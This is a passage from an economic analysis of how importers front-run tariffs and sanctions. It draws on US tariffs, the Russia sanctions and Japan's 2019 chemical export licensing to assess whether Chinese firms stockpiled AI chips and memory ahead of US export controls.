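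The next test, a smaller one, came in May 2024, when the US government announced higher tariffs on several Chinese goods, to take effect that September. In *Did Importers Try to Front-Run Recent Tariffs on China?*, Cook, Dzholos and Matschke (2025) found that imports of Chinese batteries for electric vehicles rose 15% after the announcement. Kansas City Fed data show no such rush for Chinese steel and aluminium, whose import growth fell behind that of the same metals from other suppliers. The batteries were hard to buy elsewhere. Korean companies likewise stocked up in 2019 on the Japanese chemical that was hardest to buy from anyone else.

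### Early importing in 2025, and the puzzle of servers

In 2025 the US government raised tariffs on nearly every country, and the average duty rose from 2.4% to 9.6% by December, according to *Tariffs in 2025* (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, 2026). Importers had months of warning. Goods imports rose nearly 11% in the first quarter, after adjusting for prices, and *Tariffs are Already Stalling the Economy* (Apricitas, 2025) attributes most of the record imports to medicines and computers.

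Companies clearly stockpiled medicines. Imports rose to 60% above their previous record, and drug wholesalers' inventories grew four times as fast as they ever had. Computer imports rose by more than 50%, but few of the machines went into storage. AI labs and other technology companies installed most of them, and business investment in computing equipment rose 21%.

That does not quite settle whether companies bought servers early. A company that builds a data centre six months early to escape a tariff has front-run it, but the servers will be recorded as investment instead of inventory. A fall in imports after the deadline would be better evidence of early buying. *Racing Against Tariffs* (de Soyres, Goernemann and Machol, 2025) compares two categories of imports that surged in March 2025, before a tariff announcement that the government had scheduled for 2 April. Imports of chemicals from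 the euro area fell in April, reversing most of the surge, while imports of information technology from Taiwan kept climbing.

The chemicals look like front-running, while the Taiwanese equipment looks like growth. But the government exempted most AI computers in April while promising to tax them later, so buyers still had a reason to hurry.

S&P Global's *Gold rush* (2025) challenges the front-running story more broadly. It attributes January's record rise in imports to gold, hormones and computers, and finds little early buying of other goods. But a few products can account for a lot of stockpiling, and hormones are among the medicines on which importers had most reason to fear tariffs.

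The slump came at different times for different suppliers. Early buying from China ended by February because tariffs on Chinese goods rose first, while repeated pauses kept early buying from other countries going until July, according to the Center for Global Development's *Uncertain Tariffs, Predictable Responses*. The industry's Global Port Tracker forecast that container imports would fall 13.4% from April to May, according to the Store Brands magazine article *Tariff reductions drive short term import surge* (2025). The freight company Metro Global reported a new peak in July and forecast that December's imports would be nearly 20% below the previous year's.

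Chinese exporters met part of the rush by making other customers wait. *Understanding China's 2024–25 Frontloading from the Lens of Product-Level Export Baskets* (Lu and Milkov, 2026) found that exporters put American orders first until March 2025, then sent more to other countries in April and May, apparently to fill delayed orders. When factories are already busy, early buying by one group delays everyone else. The effect would probably be stronger for AI chips, which customers often queue for.

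Importers avoided a modest share of the new US tariffs by buying sooner and changing what they bought. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that share at 13.1%, or $6.5 billion.

### A chip tariff still in waiting

Semiconductors have been under threat of a broad tariff for most of this period. On 14 January 2026 the president signed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips that includes Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The tariff took effect the next day, according to Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority* (2026), so importers had almost no time to act on the details. The White House proclamation exempted chips imported to build up the American technology supply chain. It also described a second phase, after trade talks, with a broader tariff at a "significant"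 rate and relief for companies that invest in American production.

Because of the exemption, $143.2 billion of servers and similar machines entered the United States almost untaxed in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). The Commerce Department was due to review the market for data-centre chips by 1 July, which could end the exemption, but the review had still not appeared in late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that a broad chip tariff is coming (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). Yet when the government proposed new tariffs on its major trading partners in November 2026, it left out semiconductors and IT equipment because it already handles chips under a separate law (안, 2026, *Electronic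 Times*, South Korea).

A buyer of servers in 2026 is therefore in something like the position of the importers in the 1990s, except that nobody has fixed the date of the decision. Some of the $143.2 billion may be early buying, but most of it is probably the AI boom. Ferrante, Prestipino and colleagues (2026), in *Tariffs, Investment, and the Missing Trade Collapse*, estimate that US imports, which rose under the 2025 tariffs, would have fallen by 10% without the surge in investment, which they link to AI. Because underlying demand moved that much, a rise in server imports is weak evidence of how many buyers were trying to beat a tariff.

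### How far can a tariff stand in for a ban?

A tariff raises the price of a good and a ban makes it unavailable, so a ban should usually give a stronger reason to buy early. For the chip that costs 100 today and will be worth 160 or 60 next year, buying now yields 10 on average, while waiting yields 30 without a tariff. If a 25% tariff is certain, waiting still yields 17.5, so the buyer should wait. With a 50% tariff, buying now is better only if the tariff is more than 80% likely. A 60% tariff leaves no gain from importing the chip even if it is worth 160, so buying now is better if the tariff is more than two-thirds likely, the same threshold as for a ban.

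Importers in the 1990s reacted to a much weaker threat, a 3% chance of a roughly 30% tariff. They were restocking goods they were nearly sure to sell, so ordering a month or two early cost them little. A cloud company that buys accelerators every quarter is in much the same position. A start-up that may not need its own chips is closer to the example, and the tariff record probably overstates how readily it would buy ahead.

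The amounts that buyers stockpile before a tariff and before a ban may differ even more than the timing. An importer facing a tariff can buy more later at the higher price, so it has little reason to store more than a few quarters' supply. Because a ban removes that option, a buyer facing one would want enough to last until the ban ends or the chips go out of date. For a Chinese AI company, that could mean several years of compute. Surges of 8% or 9% before a tariff are therefore a poor guide to how much such a company would want to buy before a ban, although its budget and the seller's output may limit it to far less than it wants.

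Goods can be worth stockpiling even if they lose value quickly. The median good in Alessandria and colleagues' model loses about 4.5% of its value each month, or around 42% a year, and importers still buy it early. A chip that aged at that rate could easily be worth holding for a year, though not for five.

Early buying can do more lasting damage to an export ban than to a tariff. An importer who beats a tariff costs the Treasury some revenue, but the government can collect on the next shipment. A buyer who beats an export ban keeps the chips the ban was meant to deny, and may use them for years. Avoiding 13% of a tariff causes a minor loss, but undoing the same share of a chip ban's intended effect could leave buyers with enough chips to train a model the government wanted to prevent.

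## Why do threats of sanctions sometimes raise trade and sometimes cut it?

Buyers can stock up before a ban only if sellers are willing to ship. Exporters are usually glad to ship early when a tariff is threatened. But governments impose sanctions to punish or pressure another country, and the threat of them can make sellers as well as buyers nervous. This may be why some studies find that trade rises before sanctions arrive, while the most detailed study of Russia finds that it falls.

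### Threats that came with more trade

Afesorgbor (2019), in *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade*, compared threatened and imposed sanctions between 1960 and 2009. The study used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from features such as their size and distance. Economists can then look for departures from the prediction. Imposed sanctions lowered trade between the sanctioning country and its target, while threats raised it. Afesorgbor suggested that people in both countries may stockpile before sanctions begin, but the study used data on trade flows, not stocks.

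The pattern also held for food and medicine, which governments often exempt from sanctions. Buyers may have stockpiled these goods because they distrusted the exemptions, or something other than stockpiling may raise trade during a threat. Comparing goods that keep well with goods that spoil would help settle this, as it did for Chinese exports in the 1990s.

*Winning the War* (Allen 2019), a doctoral dissertation, separates threats by who made them. It covers 180 countries from 1950 to 2005 and leaves out sanctions over trade disputes. An exporting country's sales to the target rose by 43% when it made the threat, but trade did not change significantly when the importing country made it. That fits stockpiling by buyers, since a buyer who may lose a supplier wants stock, while a seller who may lose a customer can ship more only if the customer agrees. Target countries also bought 42% more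 from their largest suppliers outside the dispute, so buyers seem to have stocked up and turned to other suppliers at the same time.

When Allen divided the threats by severity, only threats of embargoes and blockades had a significant effect on trade between the two countries. The estimate for such threats by exporters implies that sales rose to about five times their usual level, which seems too large to take literally. Governments may also be more likely to threaten partners with whom trade is already growing, and Allen's method removes each country's general ups and downs but not those particular to a pair of countries.

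Newer statistical work gives a reason for caution about both studies. Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026), in *From Imposition to Lifting*, found that the usual gravity estimates understate how much complete trade sanctions reduce trade. Those estimates show a 38% fall, while a method that lets the effect differ from case to case shows 58%. The same correction might raise or lower the estimates for threats.

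Kwon and colleagues also looked for early reactions in 795 pairs of countries where one side later imposed complete trade sanctions. Trade in the years beforehand was not significantly different from normal, though some estimates put it slightly higher. This is weak evidence against stockpiling because the data are yearly. If a government imposes sanctions in October, purchases rushed through that summer count as trade under sanctions. The test also leaves out threats that governments never carried out.

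### Russia after April 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, governments opposed to the war promised more sanctions if it continued, without describing them in detail. Nine authorities, including the United States, the European Union and Japan, put about 87% of their import sanctions into effect in March and April 2022, counting each product from each country separately. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) uses Russian customs records to study the rest, which took effect in waves until December 2023.

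The researchers compared the same narrowly defined product from different countries. If the EU was about to ban a type of pump and India was not, they could check whether Russia's imports of German pumps fell relative to Indian ones. They also removed the effects of anything that hit all of a country's goods equally in a given month, such as closed airspace or blocked payments. Before the war, goods that were later sanctioned followed the same path as other goods.

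Between the start of the war and the day a sanction took effect, imports of the affected goods averaged 34% below the level implied by the comparison. Afterwards they were 47% below it. Much of the fall therefore came while the trade was still legal, and the economists found no sign of stockpiling through direct imports from the sanctioning countries.

Companies could guess which products would be sanctioned next because once one government had sanctioned a product, others often followed months later. Trade in goods that were not sanctioned until 2023 had often begun to fall as soon as the war started.

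Trade also fell in goods that stayed legal. If the United States sanctioned a product in March 2022 and South Korea never did, Russian imports of the Korean version still tended to fall. For products that some country first sanctioned that month, imports of these legal versions fell by an average of 34%, compared with 45% for versions that later came under sanctions. The fall was shorter-lived for products first sanctioned in April 2022, lasting about three months, and for later ones it averaged 20% but varied a lot.

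Egorov and colleagues estimate that the escalation after April 2022 reduced Russia's imports by almost $36 billion by the end of 2023, or about a month and a half of imports at the 2021 rate. Goods that stayed legal account for roughly two thirds of this, $23.9 billion, because there were so many of them. The sanctions themselves account for $11 billion, and the fall in imports of goods before they were sanctioned accounts for $2.7 billion. The total may be too low because the method cannot detect a threat that reduced trade in every product equally.

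The economists think exporters were winding down business that might soon become illegal, but they write that the exact mechanism "remains unclear". Russian buyers could also have left first, to find reliable suppliers.

Eight countries friendly to Russia, including China, Turkey and Kazakhstan, shipped it about 30% more of the products that would later face sanctions, before any government had sanctioned them. (The paper gives 23%, which is the right conversion for a fall of that size, not a rise.) Most of the increase was goods from the sanctioning countries taking a longer route, and little was locally made substitutes. This suggests that Russian buyers still wanted the goods and that direct sellers had pulled back. But the rise mostly lost statistical significance when the economists estimated all the effects together.

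Companies might also have left Russia to protect their reputations. The method removes the effect of boycotts that covered all of a country's goods, but not of those concentrated in sensitive products such as electronics. Two patterns favour the threat explanation. As the war went on, trade in goods that were later sanctioned fell more sharply before the sanctions, while the fall in trade in goods that stayed legal shrank. Both would be expected if companies were getting better at predicting sanctions, and a boycott would not obviously produce them. The economists treat this comparison as only suggestive because governments chose which goods to sanction and when.

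### Japan's threat to South Korea

In the Korean case, buyers reacted in opposite ways to one announcement. Japan's July 2019 rule, issued during a dispute over wartime forced labour, required a government licence for every shipment of the three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Officials could refuse any shipment, but Kim reports that Japan never used this power to restrict trade.

Korean imports of Japanese photoresist, a light-sensitive coating used to print circuits, jumped 92%, but two months later they dropped by 66%. They stayed low for about six months, while factories presumably used up their stocks, and returned to normal a year after the announcement. Purchases of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, used to etch and clean chips, fell 82% in the first month and averaged about 12% of their earlier level over the following year and a half.

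Kim explains the difference with a model in which a company makes its product from a Japanese input and a substitute from elsewhere. An order takes two weeks to arrive, and stock loses 1.3% of its value every two weeks. Japan's announcement changes two things at once:

- Japan may refuse the next order, which is a reason to buy extra now.
- Every Japanese order now costs more because of the paperwork, which is a reason to buy from someone else.

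A company that gets nearly all of a chemical from Japan, as with photoresist, would struggle to keep producing if Japan refused an order, so it responds to a threat of sanctions by buying extra to stockpile. A company that gets less than half from Japan, as with hydrogen fluoride, can more easily order more from its other suppliers, so the same threat can lead it to buy less from Japan.

Neither the paperwork cost nor the fear of refusal is directly observable. Kim estimated the paperwork cost by measuring how much a 2012 trade agreement had eased Korean imports from the United States and assuming that Japan's rule worked equally strongly in the opposite direction. That gives a cost increase of 8% for photoresist and 20% for hydrogen fluoride. Kim estimated the fear of refusal from the number of news articles about the dispute, scaled to fit later imports. The resulting chance of refusal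 peaks at about 45% per two-week period in August 2019, which is high for a power that Japan never used. Because Kim chose this figure partly to match later imports, the model's ability to reproduce them is only partly a test of the model.

Kim also ran a version in which all three chemicals have the same paperwork cost and are equally easy to replace, differing only in Japan's initial share and how much demand fluctuates. The table shows the change in imports from Japan in July 2019.

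| Chemical | Japan's earlier share of Korean imports | Actual change | Full model | Model with equal costs and ease of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 94% | +92% | +102% | +98% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 45% | +9% | +29% | +23% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 43% | −82% | −80% | −39% |

Japan's initial share alone predicts the photoresist rush well, but it predicts less than half of the drop in hydrogen fluoride. Fluorinated polyimide, a plastic used to make films, had almost the same Japanese share as hydrogen fluoride, yet its imports rose slightly at first and then declined gradually. So a very high share seems to be a good predictor of stockpiling, but a share below one half is much less informative.

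The model also covers 12 chemicals that Japan did not restrict. It predicts that if Japan had restricted them too, imports of the six for which Japan supplied roughly 79% or more would have risen by 52% to 82%. Actual imports of four of these six rose sharply in the months after the announcement, which suggests that Korean companies expected Japan to extend its list. This is better evidence for the supplier-share result than the original three chemicals provide, because Kim did not fit the model to the unrestricted ones.

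Some Korean buyers also avoided the rule by buying through Belgium. Korean imports of photoresist from Belgium grew as Japan's exports to Belgium did, and Samsung bought between six and ten months' supply from a Belgian company owned by JSR, a Japanese chemical maker. Figures for direct trade with Japan therefore understate the stockpiling.

What replaced the Japanese hydrogen fluoride is less clear. Korean imports from China also fell, by 35%, and total imports fell by 53%. Kim infers that companies turned to Korean producers, but has no figures for domestic production.

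### What decides the direction

The studies above measure shipments, which rise when buyers rush to purchase and fall when sellers withdraw. Both can happen at once, and customs records show only the net effect. Four differences between the cases could explain why trade rose in some and fell in others.

The most obvious explanation is that sellers are more willing to sell in some cases than in others. Japanese chemical makers had profitable Korean customers and no dispute with them. Western companies selling to Russia in 2022 faced public anger, payment problems and the risk that a contract would become illegal before they could deliver. Allen's result fits this explanation if most threats between 1950 and 2005 left exporters free and willing to trade. But none of these studies counted the orders that sellers refused, so the explanation is an inference, supported mainly by the goods that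 reached Russia through other countries.

Kim tested the role of other suppliers more directly and found that heavy dependence on one seller leads to stockpiling. This can't explain Russia by itself, because Russia surely depended heavily on Western suppliers for some goods, and Kim's model would predict a rush for those. But the model assumes that the seller will fill any order the government allows. If sellers stop doing so, dependence makes the buyer more vulnerable without producing any stockpile.

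A more specific threat seems mainly to strengthen whatever response companies already favour, rather than change its direction. Japan named three chemicals, and in the same month Korean purchases of one nearly doubled while purchases of another collapsed. As sanctions on Russia became easier to predict, direct trade fell further ahead of them, and rerouting through friendly countries began earlier for products sanctioned in 2023 than for those sanctioned in 2022. A threat can also be too vague to have an effect. Egorov and colleagues found no early fall in trade in the goods sanctioned first, even though governments had warned Russia before the invasion, and they suggest that companies did not know enough to prepare.

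Paperwork that applies at once is the least tested of the four. The 12 unrestricted chemicals give some indirect evidence, because their importers could fear a ban but did not need a licence for each shipment. Kim's model, which assumes that the licences apply, predicts that Japan's share would fall by 8 to 11 percentage points for the four chemicals where it started below 60%. Japan's share actually rose for three of them and fell by two points for the fourth. This suggests that fear alone did not make companies switch, and that the licence requirement mattered more than fear for hydrogen fluoride.

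Japan's licensing requirement may have cut imports by delaying shipments. If Japanese officials took weeks to approve each one, part of the first month's 82% fall would be goods waiting for a licence rather than Korean companies deciding to buy elsewhere. Kim has no data on approval times. Purchases stayed low for 18 months, which suggests a lasting change of supplier but is weak evidence of how much of the initial fall Korean companies chose.

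### What this implies for AI chips

Chinese companies that rely on Nvidia's accelerators look more like Korean buyers of photoresist than Russian importers. They have depended heavily on one American company, which has redesigned its products several times to keep selling to them legally. Both facts suggest that they would rush to buy before an announced restriction, as long as the factories can supply the chips. Checking whether they did would require their purchase records.

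If Huawei's Ascend chips improve and take a larger share of Chinese purchases, the same American threat should lead to less stockpiling and more switching. The hydrogen fluoride case suggests that buyers who switch may not come back soon. That would weaken future threats, because a buyer with a domestic supplier has less to fear from losing a foreign one. The shares at which Korean companies changed their behaviour are a poor guide to when Chinese buyers might switch. A company that has written its software for Nvidia's chips can't replace them as easily as hydrogen fluoride, so it might keep stockpiling even when Nvidia supplies only half its chips.

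Case-by-case licensing, which BIS adopted for the H200 in January 2026, resembles Japan's shipment licences in that the buyer faces a risk of refusal and extra cost on every order. By Kim's reasoning, Chinese companies that can't replace the H200 should buy as much as they can while BIS approves sales, and companies for which a Huawei chip is good enough should order less even if BIS approves everything.

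The concentration of supply in a few companies gives buyers more reason to stockpile, but it also means a handful of wary sellers could stop most of the early buying, as Western exporters may have done in Russia. Nvidia has little reason to do that while sales remain legal and profitable. Cloud providers might be more cautious, since the rules can change in the middle of a contract. No study of threatened sanctions covers cloud contracts, so this is a guess based on how Russia's suppliers behaved.

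Chips are also easier to ship through third countries than most of the goods in these studies, because they are small and valuable. If the United States threatens only direct sales to China, some early purchases will probably go through subsidiaries or distributors elsewhere, as Samsung's photoresist purchases went through Belgium. A count of Nvidia's direct sales to China would leave out these purchases, along with any trade lost because companies stopped selling chips and equipment that were still legal to export. Such withdrawals from legal trade accounted for most of the trade lost with Russia. They would probably be smaller in China, where the market is far larger and foreign companies have more to lose by leaving.

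## Did Chinese firms buy AI chips ahead of US bans?

Chinese companies rarely publish what chips they buy, so the evidence comes from company accounts, executives' remarks and press reports citing unnamed sources. It is much better for some controls than for others. Huawei clearly built up reserves before it lost its main chip supplier in September 2020, and it probably did so again with high-bandwidth memory in 2024. Other Chinese companies placed very large orders for Nvidia's chips before the bans of 2023 and 2025, but AI companies around the world that faced no ban were also ordering heavily at the time.

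Companies buy more chips both when their business is growing and when they are preparing for a ban, but in the second case they buy more than they use. Comparing a company's chip holdings with its use is therefore better evidence of stockpiling than its orders.

### Huawei before September 2020

Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms equipment, had a year's warning before the US restricted its supply of chips made abroad. In May 2019, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted American companies' sales to Huawei, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, could still make chips that Huawei had designed. On 15 May 2020, BIS extended its rule to cover those chips if they were made with American technology.

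The rule's savings clause exempted chips already in production on 15 May if the factory finished and shipped them within 120 days, according to a Commerce Department official's remarks in Export Compliance Daily. Frumusanu (2020) reported in *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* that TSMC took no new Huawei orders after 15 May and planned no shipments after 14 September. Advanced chips take roughly three months to make, so TSMC had time to finish nearly everything it had started. But Huawei could benefit only from orders it had placed before the rule existed.

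TSMC began raising output of Huawei's Tiangang chip, the most important part of Huawei's 5G base stations, in late 2019 and shipped more than 2 million before the US cut-off, according to *Huawei out-hustles Trump by stockpiling chips needed for China 5G* (2020), a Bloomberg story in The Nation Thailand. At one point Huawei's orders were so large that TSMC's executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand.

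Huawei's accounts also suggest early buying. Its 2019 annual report lists inventories and contract costs of 167.4 billion yuan, up 73% in a year, while revenue grew 19%. Relative to the cost of what it sold, its stock rose from about 2.6 months' worth to 3.7. The figure covers all finished goods and materials, so it is unclear how much of the increase was chips. Some of it may also be normal preparation for China's 5G rollout, which was just starting. The increase came before BIS announced the 2020 rule, so if Huawei was preparing for a restriction, it was acting on a suspicion.

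The evidence on phone chips is more ambiguous. In September 2020 Counterpoint Research, a market analysis firm, relayed an estimate that Huawei had about 10 million Kirin 9000 processors, enough for about half a year of shipments. Huawei would have needed a stock like that anyway to launch its flagship Mate 40 phone in October. But the timing of production suggests hurry. TechInsights' analysis *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* dates the packaging of a closely related chip to the 35th week of 2020, about two weeks before the deadline.

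In August 2020 BIS also cut Huawei off from other companies' ready-made chips, with about four weeks' notice. The Nation Thailand's sources blamed this ban for the collapse of Huawei's phone business, while the Tiangang chips Huawei had been stockpiling for months kept its 5G business going. The two businesses differed in other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that buyers build larger reserves when they have more notice.

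### Nvidia's A800 and H800 in 2023

The A800 and H800 were attractive substitutes for the chips that BIS began requiring export licences for in October 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia made them by cutting the speed at which chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. This slows training across many chips but leaves most of each chip's computing power intact.

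American newspapers reported in June 2023 that the government might restrict these chips as well. BIS released the rule on 17 October and set it to take effect a month later, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia to apply it immediately. Chinese buyers therefore had almost four months to act on unconfirmed reports, but less than a week between the rule's release and its application to Nvidia.

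The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due that year, and the other $4 billion for chips due in 2024. The new rule would have blocked the 2024 deliveries unless BIS licensed them, so perhaps only a fifth of the $5 billion could have been stockpiled. In a case like this, a stockpile estimate based on orders would be far too high.

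Executives' remarks after the ban are more useful because they describe chips the companies already had. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said in November 2023 that the company had been first to order the H800 and had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations. Baidu said its reserves would let it keep improving its chatbot for the next one or two years. Both companies were speaking to investors and had good reason to reassure them, but a false claim about chip reserves would be hard to maintain once model releases were delayed.

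### High-bandwidth memory before December 2024

BIS restricted HBM exports on 2 December 2024 and gave exporters until the end of the month to comply. Buyers had known since the summer that restrictions were possible. In August, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and some smaller companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM, and that China had accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year.

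The best figure for a reserve comes from an early 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to a summary by the research firm TrendForce, CSIS found that Huawei had internally assessed its stock of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as enough for a full year of production. CSIS thinks Huawei may have bought much of it from Samsung before the control took effect.

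This number passed through several parties, starting with unnamed sources, before it became public, and Huawei's planners may have been optimistic. Still, it is stronger evidence of stockpiling than any of the Nvidia order figures because it compares stock with use. Rapid growth in Huawei's AI business would explain large purchases of memory, but not a year's supply in storage. Storing HBM also fits the theory's prediction for a company with its own processors.

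### H20 orders in early 2025

Bloomberg reported in late January 2025 that officials in the new administration were discussing tighter limits on Nvidia's sales to China, and on 9 April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. For about ten weeks in between, Chinese companies faced a possible ban with no published deadline.

Chinese firms, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips in the first three months of the year, according to The Information. That was nearly as much as Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong in the whole of its previous financial year, which was about $17 billion.

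Much less than that arrived. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April, before the licence requirement halted sales, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. If The Information's figure is right, buyers had received only about 29% of what they ordered. Some of the orders were probably for later in the year, but a company that orders a year's supply at once can still lose most of it if a ban takes effect without notice.

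The Chinese company DeepSeek also released a cheap and capable model in January, and other companies rushed to offer it to their customers. Reuters reported in February that this was driving the H20 orders. The H20 suited this use because, according to the Congressional Research Service, it is optimised for inference, which means running a finished model rather than training a new one. Demand for DeepSeek's model can explain why orders rose and why buyers chose the H20. It is less clear that it explains a year's worth of orders in three months. Fear of a ban probably added to the orders, but the available figures do not show by how much.

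### Renting abroad in November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally use chips they could not import by renting them abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that computing power rented abroad made up 23% of China's total in 2026 and was on course for 32% in 2027 (cited in Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). About two-thirds of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia.

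Buyers had early warning of possible new US restrictions. In January 2026 the House passed its bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22. In August, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies used Nvidia's chips remotely, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. But buyers also had reason to doubt that the restrictions would take effect. The Senate had not voted, it was unclear whether BIS had legal power over cloud services, and the Commerce Department had shelved a draft rule on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

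In the second week of November, a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a crackdown look more likely. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story of 12 November, describes the response, citing three unnamed people. A major Chinese cloud provider discussed whether to lock in Nvidia capacity abroad, some companies asked data-centre operators about reserving it, and smaller AI labs considered doing the same. Traders also began stockpiling smuggled chips inside China. BIS announced the rental rule on 15 November, and it took effect on 19 November.

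The three people gave getting ahead of a rule as the motive, which is good evidence that companies wanted to do so. But the story mentions only discussions and enquiries, with no signed contracts or quantities, so it is weak evidence that they succeeded. Public data would not settle the question, because, as Garcia Herrero notes, nobody publishes how much Southeast Asian capacity serves Chinese companies. Her own estimates for four countries in the region range from 32% of live capacity, counting only known Chinese owners and tenants, to 63% of total capacity if every unknown tenant is Chinese.

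Companies also had a reason to hurry that did not depend on BIS. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia was imposing a 51% quota for non-Chinese business on its partners. A Chinese lab that feared losing its place under this quota would have called the same data centres in the same week. Nvidia may itself have been anticipating a rule, as Western exporters seem to have done with Russia, and in that case its caution was reducing supply just as buyers tried to stock up.

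Even a signed contract would have gained a company little. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule covers data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. A chip of the H200's class has under 21,000 TPP, so the threshold is upwards of 570 chips, which is small for an AI data centre. Centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence to continue. A lab that moved into such a centre in mid-November could therefore count on about three months. A lab that had reserved space in a centre with no large Chinese customers probably got no extra time, because the grace period covers only existing services.

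Lau told investors on 18 November that all Chinese companies now had less advanced compute, "no matter when you actually started leasing" (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). He said the rule would probably affect the training timetable for Tencent's next models. In 2023 he could point to chips that Tencent already owned.

### Why China's chip import totals prove little

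Chinese customs data may reveal stockpiling that individual companies don't disclose. China imported 549.2 billion integrated circuits in 2024, 14.6% more than in 2023, and their value rose 10.4% to about $385 billion. Silicon UK's *China Chip Imports Surge Ahead Of New Export Controls* attributes the growth to companies stockpiling advanced chips.

China's chip import totals can't show that firms bought AI chips ahead of the bans. The average imported chip cost about 70 cents, so nearly all of them were ordinary parts for cars, phones and household appliances. One A800 at $10,000 costs as much as 14,000 average chips. A million AI chips at that price would have added about 2.6% to the value of the year's imports and 0.0002% to the number. AI chips also often cross the border mounted on boards or inside servers, which customs officials count under other headings.

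The growth has more ordinary explanations. Chip imports had slumped in 2023, and the 2024 total was still below the roughly $416 billion of 2022. Many imported chips also leave China again. Its chip exports rose 17.4% to $159 billion, so net imports grew about 6%. The average price of an imported chip fell about 4%, whereas a rush for expensive processors would tend to raise it, but AI chips are too small a part of the total for the average to be conclusive.

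A yearly total also doesn't show when in the year goods were imported, which was also a problem with yearly totals for American imports from China in the 1990s. Monthly figures for a narrow category, such as HBM from South Korea or servers from Taiwan, would be a much better test.

### Could ordinary demand explain the orders?

Ordinary demand could explain most Chinese purchases of Nvidia's chips in 2023. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and companies everywhere were trying to build something like it. Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2023 was 171% higher than a year before, and most of those customers faced no ban. Economists could test whether Chinese orders grew faster than everyone else's, as they did with tariffs. But the results would be hard to interpret because Nvidia could not fill all its orders, so sales partly reflect how it shared out the chips.

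The slump after a deadline is no help either, since a ban cuts legal sales anyway.

Companies also rush to buy parts for new products. Huawei needed Kirin chips for an autumn phone launch and Tiangang chips for a national 5G rollout, and it was expanding production of its Ascend AI processors when it accumulated HBM. Product cycles can explain which parts a company buys and when, but they explain a year's supply less well, since electronics companies normally avoid holding parts that long.

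Concern about prices is harder to separate from fear of a ban. A company that expects chips to become more expensive should buy early, but in China the most likely reason for a sudden price rise is a coming ban. A buyer may attribute an early order to prices when the expected ban is causing both the order and the price rise.

Some people who talk to reporters have reasons to exaggerate or play down stockpiling. Distributors and data-centre operators gain when customers believe that supply is about to end, and stories about a rush can create one. Huawei, by contrast, told Chinese phone networks that it had enough components for 2021 and beyond, and admitting to a shortage would have risked those contracts. The evidence for Huawei's stockpile still looks solid, because audited accounts and a chip with a known date support the press reports. No such evidence supports the story of the November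 2026 rush, although an official rule three days later showed that the buyers' fear was well founded.

### How long the reserves lasted

Most of the estimates are forecasts or company statements, and few people went back later to check them.

| Reserve | Control took effect | Estimated cover | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chips | September 2020 | 6 to 9 months | Counterpoint Research analysts |
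| Huawei base-station chips | September 2020 | at least 15 months | unnamed people cited by The Nation Thailand |
| Baidu's AI chips | October 2023 | 1 to 2 years of model development | company statement |
| Huawei's HBM | December 2024 | about 12 months of production | CSIS sources, summarised by TrendForce |
| Rented capacity abroad | November 2026 | up to 90 days without a licence | text of the rule |

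The range for phone chips combines two forecasts. In October 2020, Fortune (2020) cited a Counterpoint Research analysis that the chips could run out by March or April 2021. In March 2021, a Counterpoint analyst quoted in *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off* (Barrett, 2021) expected them to run out by the end of June. The reserve lasted longer than first forecast partly because Huawei was selling fewer phones. It had sold its budget brand, Honor, and its shipments outside China fell 41% in the last quarter of 2020, largely because its new phones no longer came with Google's apps.

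Chinese networks had built 690,000 base stations in about a year, and Huawei had won more than half the orders. If it supplied 345,000 stations a year, its 2 million Tiangang chips would last roughly one year at six per station or two years at three. *Despite Semiconductor Chip Supply Shortage... Chinese Huawei "Stockpiled Enough for 2 Years"* (Cha) quotes Ken Hu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, as saying in March 2021 that the company had spent heavily to stockpile "for two years". This could mean two years' supply, which would fit the longer estimate, or two years of buying. A small part of the stockpile lasted much longer, since the laptop that TechInsights took apart went on sale in late 2023.

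Barrett reports that Huawei's cash flow fell 61.5% in 2020, to $5.4 billion, and attributes the fall to the rush for chips. Huawei's revenue in the last quarter of 2020 was also 11% lower than a year before, even though it still had chips in stock. Some of this drop was due to the earlier loss of Google's apps, but a company that knows it can't restock also has reason to ration its parts from the first day.

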